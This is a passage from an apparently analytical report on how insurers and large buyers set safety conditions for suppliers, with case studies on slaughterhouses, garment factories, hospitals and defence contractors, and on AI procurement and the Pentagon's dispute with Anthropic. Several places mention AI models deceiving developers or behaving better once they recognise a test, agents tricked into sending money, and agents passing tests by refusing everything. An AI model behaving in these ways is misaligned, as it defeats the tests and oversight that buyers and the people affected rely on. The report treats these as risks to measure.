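AIUC-1 did not require a test of whether a model deceives its developers or behaves better when it notices it is being tested. AIUC wrote the standard for companies that sell or use agents. A company whose agent handles refunds can probably manage without such a test, but a frontier developer can't. An insurer that covers the refund agent also learns little about the developer's model, because the tests cover the whole product, including any filters the company has added, and the model might behave differently in another product.

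### Looking for loss data

No AI insurer appears to have published data showing that customers who met its requirements had fewer losses. AIUC has not been selling cover for long, and if it insures only certified agents, it has no uncertified customers for comparison. It could still check whether companies that barely passed certification made more claims than those that passed easily. Munich Re has sold AI cover for eight years, which should be long enough to show whether its error rates predicted later losses, but it does not seem to have released those figures.

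The best claims data on any AI system come from driverless cars. In December 2024 Swiss Re and Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, published a study of 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. They estimated from Swiss Re's records that human drivers would have generated 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over that distance. Waymo's cars generated nine property damage claims and two injury claims. Waymo had an obvious interest in the result, and two injury claims are very few, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

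An insurer could use the same method to compare two driverless-car companies and charge the safer one less. It would know which company's cars crashed less often, but not which precaution reduced the crashes. The method would work less well for failures that companies can hide, such as an AI agent leaking a contract.

### Small policies and large exposures

Anthropic's copyright settlement alone was 30 times the largest specialist AI policy, which pays $50 million, and five times OpenAI's reported cover of $300 million. Anthropic's prospectus warns of much larger losses and mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company also warns such losses could be beyond insurers' capacity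 or expertise. Governments or investors could supply more money, but insurers would still not know which developer was more likely to cause the catastrophe.

Contracts between developers and their customers also lead insurers to focus on the customer rather than the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees from the previous 12 months, though it separately protects customers against intellectual property claims. Suppose a company pays OpenAI $200,000 a year and its AI agent causes a $5 million loss. The company could recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI, so it or its insurer would bear the other $4.8 million. The insurer would have good reason to ask how the company supervises its agent, but it has no contract with OpenAI, the only one of the three that can retrain the model.

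Insurers might still influence developers through prices. Testudo considers, among other factors, which developer supplied the customer's model. If an insurer recorded the model behind every claim, it could learn that one developer's models cause more losses and charge users of those models more. Developers would then have a commercial reason to reduce those losses. However, the insurer would need many claims on each model, and a developer may replace a model before the insurer has collected enough.

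### Which risks insurers can judge

Suppose one chatbot gives a costly wrong answer in 1 percent of conversations, and a rival does so in 2 percent. A tester who runs 5,000 conversations with each should find about 50 errors in the first and 100 in the second. Two equally reliable chatbots would almost never differ that much by chance, so the insurer can safely charge the first chatbot's maker less.

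Suppose one frontier developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and its rival has a 1 in 500 chance. After ten years, the first developer has a 99 percent chance of a clean record and the second a 98 percent chance. Their claims histories will almost certainly look the same, even though the second developer is twice as dangerous.

A white paper from Privcore sorts the harms of generative AI by how many claims they produce, how large the claims are and whether they arrive together. It rates insurers as highly likely to cover two of its four groups. The third may cost more than some organisations can afford, and the fourth, which combines many large claims from related causes, may be uninsurable. These groups describe whether an insurer can bear a loss, not whether it can tell who is likely to cause one. An insurer might sell a small policy to a company whose safety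 it can't judge, because the policy's limit caps the insurer's loss.

Insurers can best judge an AI company's safety when failures are frequent and easy to recognise, such as wrong answers, declining accuracy, leaked customer data and driverless car crashes. Most insurers don't yet measure these failures, but Munich Re shows that an insurer can, at least for narrow tasks. Insurers should also be able to learn which AI agents overspend or act outside their instructions, if they pay for repeated tests of the version customers use.

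An inspector can also check some precautions against larger disasters, such as whether a developer isolates its test environments from the internet and how many people can copy its models. An insurer could reasonably charge less for good containment even without a record of catastrophes from which to calculate the discount, much as nuclear insurers rate a plant's engineering. The inspector would need access to the laboratory as well as the product, but some developers now restrict their strongest models to approved users. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that restricted releases and outdated public tests leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk", according to CSIS.

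Insurers are least able to judge the risk of deception by the model itself. They have no past claims to learn from, and a model may behave well in a test because it has recognised the test. Until researchers can reliably tell an honest model from a deceptive one, insurers can't offer a meaningful discount for honesty.

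## Do suppliers change when large buyers set safety conditions?

A large buyer receives the supplier's product and can often visit the place it comes from, while an insurer learns about a customer's safety mainly from forms and claims. Buyers of beef, clothing, hospital care and military equipment have all used this access to set safety conditions, with very different results.

### McDonald's and the slaughterhouses

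In 1996 the animal scientist Temple Grandin surveyed ten American beef plants for the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). Workers stunned cattle with a captive-bolt gun, which drives a steel rod into the animal's head. Only three plants stunned at least 95 percent of animals with the first shot, the minimum in a guideline that the meat industry adopted the next year. In *Welfare of cattle during slaughter and the prevention of nonambulatory (downer) cattle*, Grandin (2001) describes one plant where employees paralysed bulls with an electric prod even though they knew she was working for the government.

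In 1999, McDonald's began auditing its suppliers' plants with a scoring system that Grandin had designed. Its food-safety auditors already visited the plants, so she trained them to count a few more things, such as how many cattle the first shot stunned, how many bellowed, and how many were still conscious when workers hoisted them. The auditors marked each animal yes or no. A plant manager could run the same count every week and know in advance whether the plant would pass.

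In fast plants the auditors watched 100 animals. That is enough, because a plant that stuns 90 percent of its cattle with one shot would reach 95 out of 100 by luck only about once in 17 audits.

*Effect of animal welfare audits of slaughter plants* (Grandin, 2000) reports that 17 of 22 plants met the stunning standard over the first six months. By the end of 1999, 37 of 41 plants met it. *Maintenance of good animal welfare standards in beef slaughter plants* (Grandin, 2005) reports that the average share of cattle that bellowed fell from 7.7 percent in 1996 to 2.4 percent in 1999 and 1.7 percent in 2002.

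McDonald's dropped one large plant from its list of approved suppliers in 1999 and suspended several others, some of which improved and returned. Most plants could pass without spending much. They serviced their stun guns, laid non-slip flooring or moved a lamp whose reflection frightened the cattle. In *Corporations Can*, Grandin attributes over half of the improvements to getting managers to supervise the work.

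Grandin designed the scheme, trained the auditors and reported the results. The ten plants she saw in 1996 may not have been typical. Her 2005 paper gives the same four average stunning scores twice, once for the four years of audits and once for different line speeds, so one set is probably wrong. The counts of plants that passed don't depend on those averages.

The USDA was also enforcing the humane slaughter law more strictly, and Grandin (2012), in *Auditing animal welfare and making practical improvements*, partly credits its inspectors for the improvement. But the department didn't hire 18 veterinarians for this work until 2002, after most of the improvement had happened. That year, four new plants joined the restaurants' audits and three of them failed. One stunned only 19 percent of its cattle with the first shot because an untrained operator was using a broken gun. These four plants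 had been subject to the same law as the others, so the audits probably made much of the difference. By 2010, all 30 beef plants that two restaurant companies audited for stunning met the standard.

### A certificate in Karachi

Since the 1990s, clothing brands have relied on social audits, in which an inspector visits a factory, reads its records and interviews workers about pay, hours and safety. Ali Enterprises, a factory in Karachi, Pakistan, passed one in the summer of 2012 and on 20 August received a certificate under SA8000, a well-known standard for working conditions. The factory caught fire 22 days later, and more than 250 workers died.

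A government inquiry found no fire alarms, barred windows and two permanently locked exits on the second floor, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*. An illegally built wooden mezzanine had burned quickly and blocked the stairs. Survivors said their employer had forced them to lie to auditors by threatening their jobs.

Social Accountability International wrote the SA8000 standard, and a related body accredited the certifiers. One of these, the Italian company RINA, issued the factory's certificate but subcontracted the factory visit to a local firm that lacked accreditation. The German discount retailer KiK reportedly bought 90 percent of the factory's output, a figure it did not dispute. A customer that large could surely have insisted on open exits.

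RINA (2018) replied that the factory complied with the standard at the time of the audit and that conditions had changed in the two months before the fire. Someone could have locked the doors in that time, but it is harder to believe that the building itself changed. Outsiders can't check what the inspectors saw because RINA has withheld the audit report for legal reasons.

The cause of the fire remains unsettled. Pakistani courts sentenced two men to death for arson, but the Supreme Court acquitted them in June 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Top court acquits two MQM workers* (2026). Whether or not it was arson, many victims died because they could not get out.

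Unreliable audits are common, and Ali Enterprises was an extreme case. The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working* describes a study of 40,458 factory audits in 13 countries, which found that about 45 percent of the audits relied on false or unreliable information. Those audits reported shorter working hours and better compliance with wage laws than the others did. According to a Bureau of Labor Statistics book review, coaches in China help factories pass audits without meeting the code.

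Factories have good reason to hire them. A factory that admits to 80-hour weeks may lose its orders, and it has no means of shortening those weeks if the brand keeps paying the same low price. Human Rights Watch criticises the audit system for conflicts of interest, including that factories often pay for their own audits. McDonald's auditors watched cattle directly, but social auditors depend heavily on payroll records that the factory keeps and on workers it can dismiss.

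### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 garment workers. Auditing companies had assessed factories in the building, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign. Within weeks, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract that more than 200 brands eventually joined. It covered about 1,600 factories and two million workers.

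The Accord's own engineers, who didn't answer to the factory or to any one brand, checked each building's structure, wiring and fire protection. The Accord published their reports and the repair schedules, naming each factory. If a factory refused to make repairs, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it. In return, brands had to agree to terms that made the repairs affordable, such as loans, higher prices or steadier orders.

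The unions could also enforce the contract against the brands. In 2016 two global union federations took two brands to arbitration in The Hague for failing to make factories repair hazards on time. Both settled, and one paid $2.3 million, most of it for repairs.

By October 2014 the engineers had found more than 80,000 hazards in the first 1,106 factories. When the first Accord ended in May 2018, factories had fixed about 85 percent of the hazards found in their initial inspections, and the figure later passed 90 percent. Many repairs were late, and in 2018 most factories still had hazards to fix.

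These figures show that factories changed, but not how many lives the changes saved. Bangladesh has not had another garment disaster on the scale of Rana Plaza, though such disasters were rare before 2013 too. A safety scheme protects people only from the hazards it covers. In July 2017 a boiler exploded and killed 13 people at Multifabs, a factory the Accord had inspected, but the Accord did not inspect boilers at the time.

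It is hard to say how much the binding contract contributed. Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies set up a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions no comparable power to enforce it. The Alliance also used engineers and suspended factories that fell behind, and by its own count 93 percent of repairs were complete when it closed in December 2018. However, it covered fewer factories, many of which also supplied Accord brands. Factories in neither scheme came under a government programme and made much slower progress, but they were often smaller and poorer.

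### Leapfrog's survey and its drug test

Large American employers pay for much of their workers' health care. In 2000 a group of them founded Leapfrog, a nonprofit that asks hospitals about safety and publishes the results. From 2004 its voluntary survey asked hospitals to report how far they followed a long list of safe practices, and Leapfrog ranked them in four bands based on these self-reports. A hospital that did badly risked damaging its reputation and possibly losing some patients, though employers rarely stopped using a hospital altogether.

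In a 2009 *JAMA* study, Leslie Kernisan and colleagues tested whether patients were less likely to die in hospitals with better safety scores. Of the 1,075 urban hospitals that had completed the 2006 survey, they could match 155 to national records, which covered about 1.8 million hospital stays. Medical Xpress' *Higher hospital safety rating not associated with lower risk of in-hospital death* (2009) gives the death rates, adjusted for differences between patients and hospitals.

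| Score on the survey | Share of patients who died in hospital |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 1.97% |
| Second quarter | 2.04% |
| Third quarter | 1.96% |
| Highest quarter | 2.00% |

There is no trend in death rates across survey scores. Kernisan and colleagues warned that the safe practices might still matter and that self-reporting might be a poor way to measure them. A practice can also prevent infections or falls without changing the death rate much. But in 2013, hospitals' answers also had no association with their rates of two common infections, and for all but one practice, more than half of the hospitals gave themselves a perfect score.

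Leapfrog also runs a test that is much harder to pass by exaggerating. Hospital staff enter made-up patients into the hospital's own computer system and order drugs for them, including combinations that have injured or killed real people. The score is the share of dangerous orders that set off a warning. The test also includes harmless orders to catch systems that warn about everything. Staff have six hours to finish.

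*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) reports that hospitals' average score on the test rose from 53.9 percent in 2009 to 65.6 percent in 2018. The number of hospitals taking the test grew from 157 to 1,812, so part of the rise may come from a different mix of hospitals. An earlier study cited in the paper found that hospitals scoring five points higher had four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions, so the test appears to measure something that matters to patients.

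The best evidence on whether publicity made hospitals improve comes from a change in how Leapfrog labelled the scores. In 2017, a hospital that scored 50 percent or more received the top label, and one that scored just below 50 received the second-highest. Hospitals that scored 49 and 51 percent were presumably much alike, so any difference in what they did next probably came from the label.

Holmgren and Bates (2021) found in *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* that hospitals just below the line improved by 8.4 percentage points more over the following year than those just above it. The uncertainty range runs from almost zero to nearly 17 points, but a simpler method also showed a clear effect, of 4.7 points. The hospitals mostly improved simple warnings, such as those about allergies, with no clear gain in harder ones, such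 as whether a drug suits a patient's diagnosis. The improvement did not come from adding needless warnings.

Leapfrog has had more trouble with hospitals that refuse to answer its survey. It once graded them on public data alone. The University of Michigan's *Honesty may not be the best policy for hospital safety grades* reports researchers' calculation that a hospital with imperfect practices would probably get a better grade by skipping the survey than by answering it truthfully. Leapfrog later gave non-participants the lowest scores on some measures, and five Florida hospitals sued.

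On 6 March 2026 a federal judge ruled that this method "misrepresents hospital safety" and broke a state law against deceptive practices (Bloomberg Government, *Leapfrog Barred from Grading Five Florida Hospitals*, 2026). Leapfrog's president, Leah Binder, called the decision a threat to patient safety (*Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder*, 2026). That May, Leapfrog left about 450 non-participating hospitals ungraded (Mayer, *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades*, 2026). A single buyer would probably avoid this legal problem by making the test a term of its contract. It could then refuse to buy from a supplier that skipped the test, without publicly calling the supplier unsafe.

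### Defence contractors who graded themselves

Since the end of 2017, American defence contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified military information have had to meet 110 cybersecurity requirements. At first, a contractor in effect vouched for its own compliance by signing the contract. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general examined a small group of contractors and found weak passwords, missing multi-factor login and known flaws left unfixed.

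From late 2020, the Pentagon required contractors to score themselves on a scale from −203 to 110 and file the result before they could win relevant contracts. It set no minimum, so a contractor could qualify with a very low score, but many would not have wanted the Pentagon to see one.

MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, filed a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 its consultant told it that the true score was −142. The company did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims that it had defrauded the government. A whistle-blower started the case and received a share of the settlement under a law that rewards people for reporting fraud against the government.

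Together, the settlement and the inspector general's findings show that the Pentagon could not rely on a signed form, even though a false one could lead to a fraud case. One settlement doesn't show how many other scores were false.

On 10 November 2025 the Pentagon began phasing the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification into its contracts. The first phase relies mainly on self-assessment. Under the published schedule, outside assessors take over much of the checking from November 2026, and the scheme applies in full from November 2028. The Pentagon expected more than 75,000 companies to need an outside certificate, which would cost a small company about $100,000 over three years. A certificate lasts three years, and a senior official must confirm each year that the company still complies. The requirement also applies to subcontractors.

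An outside assessor would very likely have noticed the difference between 104 and −142. But contractors choose and pay their assessors, which gives assessors a reason to be lenient, and a company's security can weaken between assessments. It is too early to know whether certified contractors suffer fewer break-ins.

### Which features go with real change

Leapfrog appears twice in the comparison because hospitals reported their own safe practices in the survey but had to show how their systems performed in the drug test.

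| Scheme | What is counted | Who checks | Findings published by supplier? | Do suppliers lose business? | Help with repairs? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald's audits | Cattle stunned, bellowing or falling | Buyer's trained auditors | No | Yes | Little needed | Plants meeting the stunning standard rose from 3 of 10 to 37 of 41 |
| Clothing social audits | Mostly what records and workers report | Outside firms, often paid by the factory | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely | About 45% of audits in one large study were unreliable |
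| Bangladesh Accord | Hazards found and fixed | The Accord's engineers | Yes | Yes, from all members | Yes | About 85% of initial hazards fixed by 2018 |
| Leapfrog survey | Practices that hospitals report | The hospital | Yes | Rarely | No | No link with death rates |
| Leapfrog drug test | Dangerous orders that trigger a warning | The hospital, using an outside test | Yes | Rarely | No | Hospitals just below the top label improved more |
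| Defence contractors before certification | Security controls in place | The contractor | No | Rarely | No | Auditors found required controls missing |

In the three schemes with measured improvement, someone observed or directly tested what the buyer cared about. In the other three, the buyer relied mainly on the supplier's own claims. Putting a number on those claims did not help by itself, as MORSECORP's self-assessed score of 104 shows.

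Losing business mattered in the two schemes with the largest changes. McDonald's had to drop only one large plant before the industry took notice. In theory the Pentagon could have dropped any contractor, but it asked for a score and set no minimum. The drug test suggests that suppliers will make modest, easy improvements just to avoid a worse public label.

The effect of publishing results is harder to judge. McDonald's suppliers improved even though nobody published their individual scores, and publishing Leapfrog's survey results did not make them reliable. Publication may help most after an inspector finds a problem, because others can then see whether the supplier fixes it. RINA did not publish its report on Ali Enterprises, so others could not use it to check whether the supplier fixed any problems.

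Financial help for suppliers matters when repairs are expensive. A slaughterhouse could move a lamp for almost nothing, but strengthening the columns of an eight-storey factory can cost more than its owner can borrow. Without help, an owner might hide the problem or move the work to a subcontractor that nobody inspects.

These schemes provide limited evidence about surprise visits. An engineer can find an overloaded column during an announced visit. Surprise should matter more for violations that factories can hide for a day, such as overtime or locked doors, but many social audits were announced. Some slaughterhouses later installed cameras that outside auditors watched over the internet at random times. Grandin recommends this for maintaining standards but doesn't compare plants with and without cameras.

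Insiders could reveal problems that auditors could not find. An insider exposed MORSECORP's false score. The Accord let workers report dangers confidentially and refuse unsafe work, whereas Ali Enterprises reportedly threatened to dismiss anyone who told auditors the truth.

### How far five cases can support a rule

Five cases are too few to separate the effects of these features. Five features that can each be present or absent give 32 possible combinations, and the table has six rows. The Accord had nearly all five features, so nobody can tell from its success which ones it needed.

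The cases are also well known because they went unusually well or badly. Researchers and journalists have less reason to study a buyer whose conditions made its suppliers slightly more careful. The results aren't comparable either, because stunned animals, repaired staircases and hospital deaths are different kinds of outcome. Leapfrog's survey might have looked better if Kernisan and colleagues had measured something closer to hospitals' daily work.

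Comparisons within a case are more convincing. Leapfrog asked much the same hospitals to describe their practices and to take a test, and only the test has shown a clear link with patients' safety. Three of the four slaughterhouses that joined the audits in 2002 failed, which shows that plants outside the audits could still fall short, although four is a small number. Leapfrog's survey looks worst by the usual signs of box-ticking, which are that nearly everyone passes, nobody loses money and those who pass do no better.

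As a cautious rule, suppliers change when a buyer can check for itself whether they have complied, and they make larger or more expensive changes when the buyer is also willing to stop buying or help pay. The evidence that checking works is fairly good, but the evidence for the added effect of stopping purchases or helping pay comes mainly from McDonald's and the Accord.

### What could carry over to AI suppliers

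The drug-order test is probably the most useful example for a buyer of AI. It checks the system as the hospital has installed it, including its local settings, rather than a vendor's demonstration. This matters a lot because the choice of vendor explained only about 10 percent of the variation in hospitals' scores. Similarly, two companies could build on the same AI model and end up with one safe product and one unsafe one.

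Suppose a bank buys an AI agent to answer customers' emails and make small payments. It could set up 200 invented customers in a copy of its system, have some of them try to trick the agent into sending money, and count how often they succeed. It should mix in ordinary requests, as Leapfrog does, so an agent can't pass by refusing everything. The bank would need to write new tricks regularly and repeat the test after each update.

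As with random video audits, an outside auditor could read a random sample of what the agent did for real customers, which would be harder to stage than a test. Publishing faults until the supplier fixes them and protecting employees who report a false answer would also carry over. Large buyers could also copy the Accord by agreeing to jointly stop buying from a supplier, though they would need advice on competition law and would have fewer frontier developers to choose from than McDonald's had slaughterhouses.

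Other features depended on visible hazards. A failed stun is obvious within seconds, and a trained engineer can find a cracked column. Nobody has a comparably reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, especially if the model can tell when it is being tested.

McDonald's could also learn enough from 100 animals because it was looking for a common failure. If an AI agent does something disastrous once in 1,000 tasks, a test of 100 tasks will miss it nine times out of ten. A buyer can run far more tests on software than an auditor can on cattle, which helps catch such rare failures, but not those that appear only in situations the testers haven't imagined.

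Repairs to a building also last longer than repairs to an AI system. A factory's strengthened columns stay strong until someone adds another floor, while an AI supplier can fix a fault in March and bring it back with a new model in April. An AI buyer would therefore need something closer to McDonald's repeated audits than to a three-year certificate.

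## What do large buyers of AI ask for?

Large buyers of AI disagree about whether it needs more or fewer limits. California wants its vendors to explain how they prevent misuse. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two safety limits from its contract and barred the company from military work when it refused.

### Buyers that ask for more

On 30 March 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26, which gave two state departments 120 days to recommend certification rules for companies that want to sell AI to the state. Vendors would have to "attest to and explain" their policies, according to Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026). StateScoop reported that they would also have to document safeguards against misuse, including discrimination and privacy harms, before agencies use their tools in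 public services. These rules would cover how an AI system behaves, but the state would rely on vendors' own statements as proof, an approach that had already failed the Pentagon in cybersecurity.

Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) points out that the order lacks the force of law and does not direct agencies to re-examine existing contracts. Bloomberg Government's commentary *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* argues that vendors must comply because they can't afford to lose the market. That may be true of a firm that sells mainly to state agencies, but it is less likely to be true of a frontier developer, because California's agencies probably supply a tiny part of its revenue.

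Cities and counties have less to spend, so many of them share purchasing documents. The GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José started in 2023, gives its members a template contract and a fact sheet on which vendors describe the system's training data, how they tested it for accuracy and bias, and the conditions in which it works badly. But vendors run these tests themselves, and a small city may have nobody who can check the results.

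European public bodies can use model contract clauses that experts working with the European Commission last revised in March 2025. The longer version is for systems that EU law treats as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. It requires the supplier to manage risks, keep logs, let people oversee the system and reach an agreed level of accuracy, and it lets the buyer carry out audits. The clauses are voluntary, and they commit the supplier to a specific level of accuracy only if the buyer sets one.

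Private companies increasingly ask suppliers for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It requires a company to set up, maintain and continually improve an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews it uses to control its AI. Microsoft, for example, now requires the certificate from some suppliers whose AI has sensitive uses. An auditor visits the company to check how it manages AI, rather than what the AI does. The standard sets no maximum error rate and requires no test for deception. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. Its customers could infer from this that someone had examined the company's procedures, but not how often Claude, its AI model, misleads people.

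Lawyers also advise corporate buyers to require AI insurance, or at least a policy without an AI exclusion. This requirement affects the AI system only if the insurer tests the system before covering it, which few insurers do.

| Terms | What the supplier must do | Do they concern the model's behaviour? | Usual proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's planned certification | Explain its safeguards against misuse | Yes, through its policies | Attestation |
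| GovAI fact sheet | Report accuracy, bias and known weaknesses | Yes | The vendor's own figures |
| EU clauses for high-risk systems | Manage risks and reach agreed accuracy | Partly | Documents, or an audit if the buyer wants one |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Run a system for managing AI | No, only management | Third-party audit |
| AI insurance | Carry cover for AI losses | Only if the insurer tests the system | Proof of insurance |

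Buyers have the strongest evidence about the seller's management procedures, from which they learn the least about the model. An independent auditor checks those procedures, while most claims about what the system does come from the company selling it. This is probably because any trained auditor can read a policy, whereas a good test of behaviour has to suit the particular system.

There is little public evidence that any of these terms has changed a product. Agencies seldom announce which bidders they turned down or why, so some may have refused unsafe systems without the public knowing. To show that the terms made a difference, a buyer would need to publish the problems it found before signing a contract and which of them the vendor fixed.

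A third-party certificate is only as reliable as the audit behind it. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain security certificates, of arranging audits that were a formality. The writer said that nearly all of almost 500 leaked reports used the same text, and that the auditors' conclusions were ready before customers had supplied their evidence. Delve denied faking anything and said that independent auditors issue the reports. The start-up investor Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, soon parted ways with it. LiteLLM, an AI software company and Delve customer, said it would get certified again through another firm.

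The accusations were about data security, but such firms also sell help with ISO/IEC 42001, and their customers have the same reason to want to pass quickly. If the accusations are right, hundreds of large buyers accepted the certificates without noticing that the reports were nearly identical, although a buyer could have compared two reports in an afternoon.

### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms let military users use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack a target by itself. These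 facts were undisputed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

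Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported the limit on autonomous warfare because he thought Claude could not yet carry it out reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, so allowing any "lawful" use would permit too much. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

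Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors, none of which would hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

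Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with it. Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but said its contract and technical safeguards would still rule out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. With a rival ready to sign, the Pentagon had much less to lose by cutting off Anthropic.

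Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's account of the later ruling (*Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Vincent reported in September that the department had nearly finished moving its classified work to other models (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

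### Two designations, two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of them. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI vendors, but ruled that the government had gone much further to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that this violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

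Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had not behaved as though it feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security. Just afterwards, the department was still pursuing a contract and told Anthropic "we are very close here". Its whole written case was a four-page memorandum that officials produced after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin found that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

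On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the other designation. That designation rested on a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude information technology that poses a supply chain risk. The law defines this as the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. Anthropic argued that Congress had meant spies and saboteurs. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, replied that the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

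In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority pointed out that Anthropic admits to training restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The department was also unsure whether Claude would work when needed, because of a dispute in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Press reports connected the dispute to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

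Anthropic said it had no way to switch Claude off remotely. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't rely on models "trapped in amber". It also rejected the free-speech claim because the Pentagon had kept buying during the years Amodei campaigned for limits on AI, and acted only after he refused the contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints this part of the opinion.

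Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the words around "manipulate" in the law, such as "sabotage", suggested that Congress meant people who deceive the government. Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The two courts applied different definitions, and the D.C. Circuit said it did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower one. They did disagree about why the Pentagon acted. The majority's timeline shows that the refusal triggered the designation, but not why the Pentagon needed to do more than end the contract and find another supplier. The majority reasoned that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. That is a reasonable argument for keeping Claude out of military systems,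 but a poor one for Trump's order to civilian agencies, which was not before that court.

The evidence that Claude might fail in a war is also weaker than the majority's summary suggests. Lin found that the two restrictions existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used its model. She also examined one case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in which Claude had refused government requests. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Still, a developer can train a restriction into its next model, so the Pentagon had some reason to ask what future versions would refuse.

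The ruling could discourage the practices that safety-minded buyers want. On the majority's reading, a developer that trains its model to refuse dangerous tasks comes closer to the legal definition of a supply chain risk, even if it explains every restriction in advance. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint about ordinary licence terms in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Thayer (2026) sides with the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* because he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

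The designation may also have influenced companies it did not legally cover. The government told Lin's court that the designation before her would not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that after the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. A cautious contractor may decide that separating its military work from its other work costs more than changing models.

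On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided whether to do so as of 20 November. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that it would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

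### The draft clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates standing contracts, called schedules, through which other federal agencies buy. On 6 March 2026, a week after Hegseth's deadline, it published a draft clause for AI contracts that would have extended the Pentagon's approach across the government.

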